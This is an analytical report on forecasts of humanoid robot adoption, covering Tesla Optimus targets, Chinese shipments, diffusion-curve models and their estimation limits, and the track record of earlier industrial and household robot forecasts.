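Tesla's targets have been much too high. At a company meeting in March 2025, chief executive Elon Musk said that Tesla hoped to build about 5,000 Optimus robots that year and roughly 50,000 in 2026. Omdia estimated that Tesla shipped a few hundred at most in 2025, although that figure may omit robots Tesla kept. By September 2026, Tesla was building several hundred a week (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*). In October, it was aiming for 1,000 a week (Schurman, 2026, *Tesla Targets 1,000 Optimus Robots Produced Weekly In Rapid Production Ramp-Up*). Even if Tesla had reached that rate at the start of October, it would have built only about 13,000 more robots by the end of the year.

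Tesla has also missed dates for putting the robots to work. In June 2024, it spoke of using Optimus in its production process by the end of that year, according to Asia Business Daily's *Robots on Car Factory Conveyor Belts*. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports from the company's October earnings call that Musk now expects deliveries to outside customers around the end of 2027. Tesla must first solve problems with the robot's hands, durability and AI.

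Tesla has installed most of a production line designed to make a million robots a year. Musk said that reaching that rate would take at least a year because parts of the design were still changing. *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (Hale, 2026) reports that in December he repeated the late-2027 date for producing a useful Optimus at scale but gave no number of robots. Tesla's report to investors has a dash instead of a figure for Optimus production capacity.

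Chinese makers set less extreme targets and have done better. In January 2026, Goldman found that the leading companies each planned to increase shipments from hundreds or thousands in 2025 to thousands or tens of thousands in 2026 and 2027. AgiBot shipped about 5,100 humanoids in 2025 and roughly 14,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint. UBTech's shipments rose from about 1,000 to about 4,200 over the same periods. Both results fit the plans, though the target range was wide enough to be hard to miss.

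This comparison is somewhat unfair to Tesla. Chinese makers can meet their targets by selling robots to universities, event companies and data collection centres, which don't need a machine that can replace a worker. Tesla plans to begin outside sales with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs, which is a harder test. But Musk chose both the test and the dates. He has said that Optimus will eventually account for about 80% of Tesla's value, which gives him a strong reason to announce ambitious dates.

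### Shipments and labour replaced

A forecaster can get the number of shipments about right and still be wrong about how much work the robots will do. Goldman forecast 20,000 shipments for 2025, and IDC counted 18,000. If all 20,000 robots had worked in factories at the efficiency Goldman assumed in its payback calculation, twice a person's, they would have done the work of 40,000 people. But only about 16% of humanoids were then going to buyers who might put them to productive work, which makes about 2,900 of the 18,000 shipped. At half a worker's output each, those robots would have done the work of fewer than 1,500 people, even if all of them had been in full use.

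The mix of buyers also differed from the one in Goldman Sachs' long-range forecast. Laboratories, schools, event companies and data collection centres dominated demand in 2025, whereas Goldman's *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024) forecast more than 250,000 shipments in 2030, almost all for industrial use. If the same kinds of buyers as in 2025 bought that many robots in 2030, Goldman would be right about the total but wrong about the source of demand.

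High shipments support the forecasts in some ways. They show that factories can build humanoids in quantity, they help makers cut costs, and robots in data collection centres may produce the training data that later models need. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus robots collect such data by practising tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. Those robots would not replace any workers, but they alone could make up a quarter to a half of the 40,000 humanoids that Morgan Stanley expected in the United States by 2030.

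## Can an adoption curve be fitted to a few years of sales?

An adoption curve shows how a technology spreads over time, usually slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off at a ceiling. A forecaster can easily fit one to humanoid shipments from 2024 to 2026. The fit gives a rough estimate of current growth but almost no information about the ceiling, which matters most for a forecast to 2050. Forecasters have to estimate the ceiling from other sources, such as job counts or the histories of other products.

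### Four growth equations

Four equations are common in adoption forecasts. In the versions below, A is the number of robots in use, t is time in years, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, in robots per year. Exponential growth is the simplest:

dA/dt = rA

At a constant growth rate r, a market that starts with A₀ robots has A₀e^(rt) after t years, where e is about 2.718. If r is 0.69, the number doubles every year. The equation has no upper limit, so it fits a market where each robot in use leads to the same number of new sales every year, perhaps because other companies see it at work, and sellers never run out of new customers.

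Logistic growth adds a ceiling, C:

dA/dt = rA(1 − A/C)

The term in brackets is the share of the market that makers have not yet reached. At first it is nearly 1, so growth looks exponential. Yearly additions peak when A reaches half of C. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, compares logistic growth to an epidemic in a population that mixes evenly. For robots, this would mean that companies buy because they see other companies' robots, and that every company is equally likely to see one and copy the idea.

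Gompertz growth slows down earlier:

dA/dt = rA ln(C/A)

The natural logarithm, ln(C/A), is large when A is far below the ceiling, C, and shrinks as A rises. Percentage growth therefore declines from the start, and yearly additions peak when A reaches about 37% of the ceiling. The equation suits a market where the most eager customers buy first and each new group is harder to persuade.

The Bass model separates two reasons for buying. Frank Bass introduced it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969):

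dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

F is the fraction of eventual buyers who have already bought. The innovation coefficient, p, measures how readily people buy regardless of what others do, and the imitation coefficient, q, measures how strongly earlier buyers influence them. The ceiling, m, is the eventual number of buyers, so m times F is the number of buyers so far. Sales peak ln(q/p)/(p + q) years after launch, according to a survey of such models by Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*. With p at 0.01 and q at 0.4, that is nine years. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes a logistic with r equal to q.

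Bass tested the model on historical data for eleven consumer durables, and it predicted the size and timing of peak sales well. The basic version covers only first purchases, but humanoid shipments will increasingly include replacements for worn-out robots. Langrené and colleagues describe later versions that allow for repeat purchases and price changes.

The basic forms of all four equations keep their coefficients constant, including the ceiling where there is one. This is a strong assumption for humanoids, because a cheaper or more capable robot would have more potential customers.

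### One set of early sales, three ceilings

Suppose that 20,000 humanoids were in use at the end of 2025 and that their number initially doubles every year. Solving the logistic equation gives the number after t years:

A(t) = C / (1 + (C/A₀ − 1)e^(−rt))

For a ceiling of 1 million, C/A₀ − 1 is 49. After two years of doubling, e^(−rt) is 1/4, so the number at the end of 2027 is 1,000,000 / (1 + 49/4), or about 75,000. The same calculation gives these results for other years and ceilings.

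| Ceiling | End of 2027 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 | End of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 75,000 | 395,000 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 100 million | 80,000 | 636,000 | 17 million | 87 million |
| 1 billion | 80,000 | 640,000 | 20 million | 396 million |

At the end of 2027, the highest and lowest curves differ by only 6%, although one ceiling is a thousand times the other. Published estimates of humanoid shipments in 2025 differ by more than 50%, so no existing count is precise enough to distinguish between these curves. The curves with ceilings of 100 million and 1 billion stay within 10% of each other until the spring of 2035.

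The ceiling therefore has little effect on a 2035 forecast unless it is quite low. The growth rate matters much more. With a ceiling of 1 billion robots, initial growth of 80% a year gives 7 million in 2035, and 120% gives 50 million.

The type of curve also affects the long-range forecast. A Gompertz curve with the same starting number, the same initial growth rate and a ceiling of 1 billion gives about 73,000 robots at the end of 2027, close to the logistic figure of 80,000. By 2035 it gives 3.3 million, a sixth of the logistic figure. In 2050 the logistic curve has practically reached the ceiling, while the Gompertz curve is at about 113 million.

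Actual growth has been faster than in the example. By Counterpoint's figures, the installed base roughly tripled in the first nine months of 2026. Growth can't continue at that rate for long, but the data don't show when it will slow.

### What happened with real products

In *Problems in Predicting New Product Growth for Consumer Durables*, Heeler and Hustad (1980) found the same problem in real sales data. They applied the Bass model to products in several countries and found that, with limited data, its estimates were unstable and consistently put the sales peak too early.

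*Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) refitted the Bass model to twelve innovations as more data came in. It noted that the estimated ceiling in such studies is often close to the number of buyers at the last observation, which would mean the market was almost full whenever the data ended. When the observed number of buyers rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5% and the imitation coefficient fell by about 10%.

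They then generated artificial sales from the Bass model itself, so that the equation was exactly right, and found similar drift. Under realistic conditions the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low and the imitation coefficient 30% too high. Adding parameters to make the model more flexible made the estimates drift more in six innovations. A follow-up, *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* (Bemmaor and Lee, 2002), found that the direction of the drift depends on whether the adoption curve leans left or right, so a forecaster can't simply add a standard correction.

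Newer products show the problem as well. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) compared several ways of predicting how many households would install solar panels. The Bass model's predictions for later quarters were off by 47% on average, because adoption was still early and had not yet formed an S-shape. The best model, which represented each household's choice between buying now and waiting, was off by 16%. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) found that the Bass and logistic models described the growth of another solar market equally well, because the Bass model's fitted innovation coefficient was indistinguishable from zero.

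For electric cars, even the existence of a ceiling was hard to detect. *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023) fitted exponential, logistic and Bass curves to 20 sets of figures. In most cases, the exponential curve, which has no ceiling, fitted about as well as the logistic curve, which has one. People will not buy an unlimited number of electric cars, so there must be a ceiling, but it had not yet affected the data.

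Fitted ceilings are more often too low than too high, so these errors do not imply that the humanoid forecasts are overestimates. A curve fitted to humanoid sales today could well underestimate the eventual market. Modis, a physicist who has fitted thousands of S-curves, warned of this bias in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007). To compensate, he makes several fits and keeps the one with the highest reasonable ceiling. His forecast for American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low after ten years.

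### How much data would be enough?

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, ran some 35,000 fits on simulated data. They found that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. If the ceiling were 1 billion humanoids, half of the curve would be 500 million robots, and makers have shipped fewer than 60,000.

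In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier ran a smaller simulation. She generated points from an S-curve, added random errors and refitted the curve as each new point arrived. The fit was still wrong in the middle of the curve, where growth is steady, and became right only once growth started to level off.

There is also a mathematical limit on how early a forecaster can estimate the ceiling, N. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) treats each purchase as a random event whose probability follows the Bass model. It assumes that everything except N is already known, which makes the forecaster's task much easier. Even so, after k purchases, the squared relative error in the estimate of N is on average at least proportional to N²/k³, so the estimate becomes accurate only when k is well above N^(2/3).

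A ceiling of N purchases can be detected only from the slowdown in growth it causes. After k purchases the slowdown is about k/N, which is tiny at first and easily lost among chance variations in when people buy. Reaching N^(2/3) purchases takes at least two thirds of the time from launch to peak sales if imitation drives nearly all sales, and a smaller share if many people buy without waiting for others.

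Putting possible humanoid ceilings into this formula gives the following thresholds:

- For a ceiling of 1 million, N^(2/3) is 10,000 robots. Makers have already passed that number, but a ceiling of 1 million would so far have slowed growth by only about 6%, much less than growth has varied for other reasons.
- For a ceiling of 100 million, the threshold is about 215,000 robots.
- For a ceiling of 1 billion, it is 1 million robots. The 1 billion curve in the example above would reach that number in the summer of 2031.

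In practice, it would take longer to tell a ceiling of 100 million from one of 1 billion. In the summer of 2031, the curve for the lower ceiling would be only about 1% below the other. Detecting that gap would require nearly perfect counts and a growth rate that changed only because of the ceiling. Bulk orders would add to the difficulty, because one customer's decision to buy a thousand robots would count as a single event.

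Baek and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon products, using reviews as a stand-in for sales, and on flu seasons in the United States, which follow similar equations. The errors in the estimated ceilings were about as large as the theory predicted. About half of the forecasts made two thirds of the way to the peak of a flu season missed its height by more than 50%. Almost 90% came within 50% of the height when the researchers supplied the true value of N.

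### Ceilings from other products

The proof by Baek and colleagues applies only to forecasts that are based solely on sales data and are right on average. A forecaster with outside information about the ceiling, N, can do better. During the Covid pandemic, the researchers estimated N in American regions where infections had peaked and used the results for similar regions where they had not. No country's humanoid market has peaked yet, so forecasters of humanoid sales have to borrow estimates of N from other products.

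Marketing researchers have collected many of the necessary figures. *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) combines 213 applications and shows how to update their averages with early data from a new product. *New Models from Old* describes a similar method that starts from the sales histories of dissimilar products and gives more weight to the new product's own sales as they arrive.

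In the Bass model, first-year sales are roughly the innovation coefficient, p, times the market's ceiling. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, an online textbook chapter, gives average values of p from 0.0007 to 0.03. If 2025 counts as the first year of the humanoid market, with Counterpoint's figure of 16,000 shipments, those values imply a ceiling between about 500,000 and 23 million robots. A ceiling of 1 billion would require a p of 0.000016, less than a fortieth of the lowest average.

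This calculation is weak evidence against a ceiling of 1 billion. The averages come mostly from products that did their job when they went on sale, and most humanoids can't yet do the work that the forecasts assume. If useful humanoids arrive in 2030, that will be the market's effective first year, and sales in 2025 will be of little use to forecasters. But the calculation does show how much the result depends on which past products are used for comparison. Past products also give too favourable a picture, because researchers have little data on the ones that failed.

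### Predicting ownership from a product's qualities

In *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*, Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026) tried to predict ownership without using sales curves or hand-picked comparisons. In 2022, they asked 678 American adults which of 65 consumer technologies their households owned. Respondents also rated the technologies they knew on usefulness, enjoyment, ease of use and social influence (whether friends and family would encourage them to use the product). In 2026, the researchers had two AI language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, rate the technologies on the same four qualities.

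The researchers then predicted the ownership of each technology from its ratings and its age, using a formula fitted to the other 64. A formula based on age alone was off by 14.4 percentage points on average. Adding the human ratings reduced the error to 12.0 points, while adding GPT-5.5's ratings instead reduced it to 7.5 and Claude's to 7.1. When the researchers randomly shuffled Claude's ratings among the technologies, the average error rose to 14.8 points, so the improvement came from the ratings. Ease of use had the most weight in the formula.

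Unlike the human raters, the language models had by 2026 learned from public sources which of the 65 products had become common, and this could have influenced their ratings. A comparison of older and newer versions of each model on products launched in 2024 and 2025 found no sign of this. The same check was impossible for the original 65, because the training data of even the older versions included how those products had fared. The smaller improvement from the human ratings is therefore the more reliable result.

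The method did not predict change. A second survey in 2025 measured the change in ownership over three years. Assuming no change gave an average error of 3.2 points, and a formula using only each product's age and its ownership in 2022 gave 2.6. Adding the ratings made almost no difference. Vartanova and colleagues regard the result as inconclusive because ownership of most products had barely changed. The ratings were also the same for both dates, so they could help predict a change only by indicating which products still had room to grow.

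The method might therefore help forecasters estimate how many households would eventually own a humanoid with certain qualities, but not when they would buy one. The paper illustrates this with predictions of ownership in 2027 for two humanoids. For Neo, a home robot from 1X, it predicts 1.04% using Claude's ratings and 0.44% using GPT-5.5's. For Unitree's R1, a cheaper machine for developers, it predicts 0.36% and 0.17%.

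These percentages are almost certainly too high. The United States has roughly 130 million households, so 0.44% ownership would mean more than 500,000 Neos, about ten times as many humanoids as all makers worldwide had shipped by September 2026. The survey respondents are not a representative sample of Americans, but that can't explain such a large gap. The formula is based on products that had been on sale for at least four years, and it doesn't account for how many robots a factory can build. Its typical errors are 7 points or more, so it also can't reliably distinguish 1% ownership from 0.01%.

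### How fast the installed base would have to grow

Converting long-range forecasts into yearly growth rates allows comparison with other technologies. The table below starts from 10,000 humanoids in use in 2025, a round figure that appears in some of the literature.

| Forecast | Period | Change in robots in use | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, whole period | 2025–2050 | 10,000 to 1 billion | 58% |
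| Morgan Stanley, to 2035 | 2025–2035 | 10,000 to 13 million | 105% |
| Morgan Stanley, after 2035 | 2035–2050 | 13 million to 1 billion | 34% |
| Bank of America | 2025–2060 | 10,000 to 3 billion | 43% |

Morgan Stanley's forecast requires much faster growth in the first decade than its average of 58% a year for the whole period. At a constant 58%, there would be only 1 million humanoids in 2035, not the 13 million the bank forecasts. To reach 13 million, the number would have to slightly more than double every year for ten years. Strong growth in 2026 has already lowered the required rate somewhat. Starting from the roughly 57,000 robots shipped by the end of September, growth of about 80% a year would be enough to reach 13 million by the end of 2035.

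For comparison, cumulative launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket rose from 46 to 582 in eight years, or about 38% a year, according to the roboticist Rodney Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). Brooks calls this a very high sustained rate for any complex technology. At the same rate from September 2026, the number of humanoids would reach about 1.1 million at the end of 2035 and 140 million at the end of 2050. Rockets are a pessimistic comparison, though, because they are far more expensive than humanoids. About half of the launches also carried SpaceX's own payloads, so growth depended heavily on one company's plans.

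Electric cars are a closer match, since factories make them in large numbers and ordinary customers buy them. *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* fitted imitation coefficients of 0.34 to 0.62. At those values, imitation alone would produce early growth of about 40% to 86% a year. The top of that range is slightly above the growth that Morgan Stanley's path now requires. But a fitted coefficient doesn't show how long such growth lasted. Electric cars also replaced a product that people already knew they wanted, and their makers could use existing roads, dealers and many existing suppliers.

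Cars show that people can build and use more than a billion complex machines. About 1.7 billion motor vehicles, excluding motorcycles, were in use in 2023, but reaching that number took more than a century. If there were 10,000 in 1900, the number grew by an average of about 10% a year. Growth was much faster in the early decades, so the average is a poor guide to how fast a young industry can grow. It is more relevant to the later years of the forecasts, when makers would need to add tens of millions of robots a year while also replacing old ones.

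### A curve fitted to a forecast

Growth in Morgan Stanley's path is much faster before 2035 than afterwards, so no single growth rate describes it. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) looks for an equation that describes the whole path. The paper is mainly about whether humanoids could outnumber people, including a hypothetical case in which robots build robots, but it first fits a curve to growth from conventional factories.

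They needed data for the years from 2025 to 2050, nearly all of which are in the future, so they built them from forecasts in three steps:

1. They took 10,000 robots in 2025 as the starting point and Morgan Stanley's 1 billion in 2050 as the end point.
2. For the years in between, they used a Morgan Stanley scenario for the United States, with a figure for every second year from 40,000 robots in 2030 to 62.7 million in 2050.
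3. They divided each American figure by 62.7 million and multiplied it by 1 billion. The 40,000 American robots in 2030 became about 638,000 worldwide.

This gave twelve points. Zaccone and colleagues forced each curve through the first and last points and measured its errors at the others in logarithms, so that missing by a factor of two counts equally in 2030 and 2048. The last column shows each error as a typical ratio between the curve and the points.

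| Curve | Log error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.98 | a factor of 7 |
| Logistic | 0.47 | a factor of 1.6 |
| Gompertz | 0.19 | a factor of 1.2 |
| Zaccone and colleagues' equation | 0.03 | 3% |

Their equation is da/dt = (q + ra)exp(Ka^γ), where a is the number of robots in billions. Here q is a steady flow of new robots regardless of how many already exist, and r is the growth that comes from an expanding industry. K and γ control how growth slows as the number of robots rises. In the best fit, q is about 10,500 robots a year, r is 0.65, K is −1.89 and γ is 0.59. The curve has no ceiling. It is still rising by almost 10% a year in 2050 and, if extended, reaches about 4 billion robots in 2100.

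The ranking of the curves mostly reflects the shape of the bank's scenario. In the American figures, growth falls from about 96% a year in 2032–2034 to 49% in 2038–2040 and 10% in 2048–2050. The Gompertz curve fits this long decline better than the logistic curve, in which growth stays nearly constant until the market begins to fill. The new equation has more adjustable parameters than either. Zaccone and colleagues used a statistical test that penalises extra parameters, and their equation still performed much better than the other two. But the ten points between the fixed ends all come from one scenario and are not independent evidence.

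A close fit therefore shows only that the equation can reproduce Morgan Stanley's assumptions. Zaccone and colleagues write that the fit is "not evidence of predictive accuracy for future global deployments". Their curve gives 13.1 million robots in 2035, almost exactly Morgan Stanley's own world forecast. This match suggests that the bank used a similar growth pattern for the United States and the world, not that either forecast is accurate. If that pattern is wrong, the curve will be wrong in the same way.

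The rescaling also assumes that the whole world will adopt humanoids on the American timetable, although Chinese customers have bought more than three quarters of the humanoids sold so far. The American scenario matches the bank's June 2024 forecast for the United States, which the bank has since raised. The twelve points therefore combine the timing of an older forecast with the total of a newer one.

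Zaccone and colleagues write that yearly counts of robots in use will provide the decisive test. The first counts are already above the curve. Their published parameters give a rise from 10,000 to about 34,000 robots in the first year, but Counterpoint's count passed that total in the first half of 2026. Part of the difference comes from the curve's low starting figure, since about 19,000 humanoids had already shipped by the end of 2025.

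## How did earlier forecasts of robot numbers turn out?

Most past forecasts of robot numbers were too high. Industrial robots, which are programmable arms that weld, paint or move parts in factories, can do fewer things than humanoids are meant to do, but their history is long enough to test forecasts against. In the early 1980s, forecasters expected American factories to have 50,000 to 150,000 industrial robots by 1990, but the actual number was about 37,000. Forecasts for Japan in 1995 were closer, while a Japanese forecast for household robots in 2010 was far too high. China is the main exception to this slow growth, with more than 2 million industrial robots by 2024.

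### American factories in the 1980s

*Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, by Hunt and Hunt (1983) of the Upjohn Institute, an American employment research organisation, forecast 50,000 to 100,000 robots in 1990, up from about 7,000 at the end of 1982. Hunt and Hunt thought that press reports had greatly exaggerated the coming change. One widely quoted prediction was that 1.5 million technicians would be working on robots by 1990. That would have meant ten technicians per robot even if there were 150,000 robots, the highest number that industry experts expected.

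Hunt and Hunt also collected the main rival forecasts. The actual figure of 37,000 comes from the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991), which gives no date for the count.

| Forecaster | Robots in use, 1990 | Robots sold in 1990 | Forecast stock as a multiple of 37,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000–100,000 | – | 1.4–2.7 |
| Robot Institute of America, a trade association | 75,000–100,000 | – | 2.0–2.7 |
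| Paul Aron, Daiwa Securities | about 94,500 | 21,575 | 2.6 |
| Laura Conigliaro, Prudential-Bache | 122,000 | 31,350 | 3.3 |
| University of Michigan expert survey | 150,000 | 33,333 | 4.1 |
| Joseph Engelberger, Unimation | 150,000 | 40,000 | 4.1 |

The rival forecasts imply growth of 35% to 45% a year for the whole decade. Starting from 6,800 robots at the end of 1982, growth of 30% a year leads to about 55,000 in 1990, while 40% leads to about 100,000. Because the total depends so heavily on the growth rate, Hunt and Hunt refused to give a single number.

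The Michigan forecast came from a Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions over several rounds so that their estimates can converge. Between 36 and 60 people took part in three rounds. They expected a market of nearly $2 billion, about half for robots and the rest for surrounding equipment. At an average price of $30,000, $1 billion would buy 33,333 robots. Up to 90% of participants worked for companies that used robots, yet their forecast for 1990 was as high as that of Engelberger, who ran the country's largest robot maker. A financial interest in selling robots therefore can't fully explain the high forecasts.

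General Motors, the largest American car maker, planned to increase the number of robots in its factories from 302 in 1980 to 14,000 in 1990, or 47% more each year. Welding robots were the largest group in 1980, at 138, but assembly robots were to become the largest by 1990, growing from 17 to 5,000. About three quarters of the assembly robots would arrive after 1985, because assembly was still too difficult. Much of the plan therefore depended on robots putting together a product of perhaps 8 to 16 parts without a mistake for 14 hours a day, which they had not yet shown they could do in a working factory.

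Hunt and Hunt made their own forecast by estimating how many robots would be used for welding, painting, assembly and machine loading in car plants and in other factories. They expected 15,000 to 25,000 in the car industry, a range centred on the companies' announced plans, and 35,000 to 75,000 elsewhere. They gave several reasons for expecting less growth than others did, including a shortage of engineers, the high cost of installation and the likelihood of recessions. Even so, their minimum total of 50,000 was about a third too high.

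### Three good years, then a flat market

The forecasts looked accurate at first. Tani (1987) put the American stock at 20,000 robots in 1985 in *International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration*. Hunt and Hunt's fastest growth path, 40% a year, would have given about 19,000. Someone checking the forecasts in 1986 could reasonably have concluded that they were too cautious. If the count of 37,000 is for the end of 1990, growth fell to about 13% a year after 1985.

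Car makers were the main cause of the slowdown. GMFanuc, a joint venture of General Motors and the Japanese company Fanuc, lost $90 million in orders from car companies, which blamed slow sales and a shortage of cash. GMFanuc's sales fell to a low of $103 million in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times.

The U.S. Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* found that shipments by American makers fell by 33% between 1984 and 1989, from $225.5 million to $150.6 million, while imports doubled from $88.4 million to $181.4 million. Together, shipments and imports totaled about $314 million in 1984 and $332 million in 1989, which suggests that domestic sales barely grew. These totals are only a rough measure of domestic demand because they include some robots that American makers exported.

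When sales are flat, the number of robots in use still rises, but by a similar amount each year instead of a similar percentage. The sales forecasts were therefore further off than the forecasts of robots in use. Customers ordered 1,236 robots in the third quarter of 1990, a pace of about 5,000 a year, compared with forecasts of 21,575 to 40,000.

The Commerce Department gave several reasons for the slow market. Early American robots were often too complicated, and buyers expected unrealistic productivity gains. American manufacturers also had plenty of unskilled and semi-skilled workers who cost less than robots, unlike manufacturers in Japan, Sweden and West Germany. Many factories had old machinery that was hard to combine with robots. Cheap labour is the most relevant of these reasons to humanoids, because today's forecasts also depend on robots costing less than available workers.

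Robot numbers in the United States did eventually reach these forecast levels. WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995) reported the trade association's estimate that 53,000 robots were at work in the country, so Hunt and Hunt's minimum was reached about four years late. Assembly's *Robotics Industry Had a Record 2005* put the number at an estimated 158,000, so the forecasts of 150,000 came true roughly 15 years late.

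Comparing robots with an earlier technology would have been a useful check on the forecasts. Hunt and Hunt described the spread of numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal as directed by a program. The number of these tools grew by 36% in 1966 but by less than 6% in 1971, and by an average of about 15% a year from 1965 to 1981. Applying that average to 7,000 robots gives about 21,000 in 1990. The true number was higher, but closer to this than to any rival forecast in the table.

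### A job count from the same period

Robert Ayres and Steven Miller of Carnegie-Mellon University used a method similar to the job counts behind some humanoid forecasts. They asked 16 companies that used robots what share of the work in 32 occupations robots could take over. They estimated from the answers that robots already on sale could in theory replace about 1 million of the 8 million machine operators in American manufacturing, and that robots with simple sight or touch could replace 3 million. They expected this to take at least 20 years, and thought it conceivable that robots would replace nearly all operators by 2025.

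Hunt and Hunt objected that estimates like Ayres and Miller's describe what robots could do at some unspecified time, not what companies will buy by a given date. Hunt and Hunt's own forecast assumed that each robot would eliminate two jobs. At that rate, the 158,000 robots in use after 2005 did the work of about 316,000 people. Ayres and Miller had estimated that robots could technically do 3 million jobs. They didn't predict when robots would take all of them, so their estimate wasn't a failed sales forecast, but anyone who had used it as one would have overestimated by a factor of nearly ten.

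### Japan

Comparisons with Japan require care because its industry defined robots much more broadly. Its definition included manual manipulators, which a person operates directly, and fixed-sequence machines, which repeat one set of movements. The U.S. International Trade Commission followed American practice and excluded both from its 1983 study. Tani also excluded them when comparing countries, and counted 93,000 robots in Japan in 1985, more than four times the American total.

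A second paper by the same researcher, *Future Penetration of Advanced Industrial Robots in the Japanese Manufacturing Industry* (Tani, 1987), forecasts only "advanced" robots, meaning those that replay recorded movements, follow numerical programs or use sensors to guide their actions. Tani first fitted a logistic curve to the number in use. The curve fitted the data very well and levelled off at 141,600 robots.

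Tani then built a model in which companies choose between workers and robots according to their relative cost. Its central equation is:

P/W = 0.462 × (U/L)^(−0.283)

P is the price of a robot, W is a year's wage, U is the number of robots and L is the number of workers. Rearranging the equation shows that if robots become 10% cheaper relative to wages, companies use about 45% more of them per worker. In the model, the price also falls as makers build more robots, so higher wages lead to more robots, which lowers the price and leads to still more.

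| Forecast | Advanced robots in 1990 | Advanced robots in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | at most 141,600 | at most 141,600 |
| Tani's model, no wage growth | 86,400 | 117,500 |
| Tani's model, wages up 2% a year (main case) | about 154,000 | 365,200 |
| Tani's model, wages up 4% a year | 282,100 | 1,184,000 |
| Japanese trade association | 161,600 | 327,400 |

The trade association based its forecast on a survey of robot users. The forecast agreed well with Tani's main case, but this is little evidence of the model's accuracy, because raising wage growth from zero to 4% increases the 1995 forecast tenfold. The equation's coefficients come from just six years of data. Tani considered the model too sensitive to wages and tried a second version without a separate wage assumption. That version forecast 155,000 robots in 1995, less than half as many as the main case.

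The actual stock of advanced robots is uncertain, but other figures allow a rough estimate for 1995. Robotica's *News from the International Federation of Robotics* (1996) reported that Japanese companies installed 387,290 robots, including simpler types, between 1986 and 1995. Tani assumed that a robot lasts seven years, so the comparable stock is the number installed from 1989 to 1995.

- If companies had installed the same number every year, the seven-year total would be about 271,000. The true figure is probably higher, because the busiest year, 1990, falls within the period.
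- Japan's stock grew by about 26,000 in 1985. If companies installed that many in each of the next three years, about 310,000 of the robots date from 1989 or later.
- Advanced robots made up about 62% of the Japanese stock in 1985, by Tani's figures, and their share was rising. A share between 62% and 100% gives 170,000 to 310,000 advanced robots in 1995.

On this estimate, Tani's main forecast was too high by at least 18% and possibly by a factor of two. The trade association's forecast was between 6% and about 95% too high. The logistic ceiling was too low, like many of the fitted ceilings in studies of other products. The main forecasts for 1990 may have been close. The Los Angeles Times reported a total of 176,000 robots in Japan but gave no date or breakdown by type.

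The error for 1995 was moderate because two larger changes, a boom and then a slump, partly cancelled out. Installations exceeded 60,000 in 1990, according to *UN World Robot Statistics 1999*, but fell to 36,563 in 1995 after the Japanese economy slumped. Kusuda, in *A History of Japanese Industrial Robotics*, attributes the growth of the 1980s to heavy investment and an extreme sense of labour shortage, and the later stagnation to the end of the economic bubble. By 1998, Japanese companies were retiring more robots than they installed.

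### Applying one country's curve to another

In the international comparison, Tani found that robots per factory worker had grown by about 47% a year in six large economies, and that all six had followed roughly the same curve at different times. The United States was 4.3 years behind Japan. Tani suggested that forecasters could use Japan's curve to predict growth elsewhere.

The suggestion proved wrong for the United States. Japan had 7.5 robots per thousand factory workers in 1985, so American factories should have reached that level in about 1990. That would have meant about 145,000 robots, given the size of the American workforce at the time. The country actually had 37,000, or about 1.9 per thousand workers, a level Japan had reached in 1981. The American lag behind Japan had therefore grown from about four years to about nine.

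The same problem could affect the humanoid curve that Zaccone and colleagues fitted to a scaled-up American scenario. Countries can follow similar paths for several years and then diverge because their wages, investment or industries differ.

### Household robots

Forecasts for home robots have a shorter track record, and one of the best documented was badly wrong. *Research and Development Trends in Robot Technology* (Komatsu, 2004) reported the Japan Robot Association's forecast that the household market would reach ¥1.5 trillion by 2010 and ¥4.1 trillion by 2025. At the time, home robots brought in about ¥5 billion a year. To reach the 2010 figure, sales would have had to grow 300-fold in about seven years, or roughly 126% a year. The household market would then have been three times the size of Japan's entire robot output, most of which was for factories.

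The forecast sales of ¥1.5 trillion would mean 7.5 million robots a year at ¥200,000 each, the estimated price of a robot vacuum cleaner that Hitachi was developing. Actual sales were far lower. The American company iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, had worldwide revenue of about $400 million (about ¥35 billion) in 2010. Even if all of that had come from Japanese households, it would have been only about 2% of the forecast.

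The case for household robots was much like the present one for humanoids. Komatsu cited Japan's ageing population, its low birth rate and the need for help with housework and care. These needs were real, but the machines could not meet them. Homes are far less orderly than factories, and a robot moving around a home has to recognise its surroundings and avoid hurting people. Honda's ASIMO, a walking humanoid, could operate for only about 30 minutes on its battery. Komatsu reported that experts doubted the future of the technology despite public enthusiasm.

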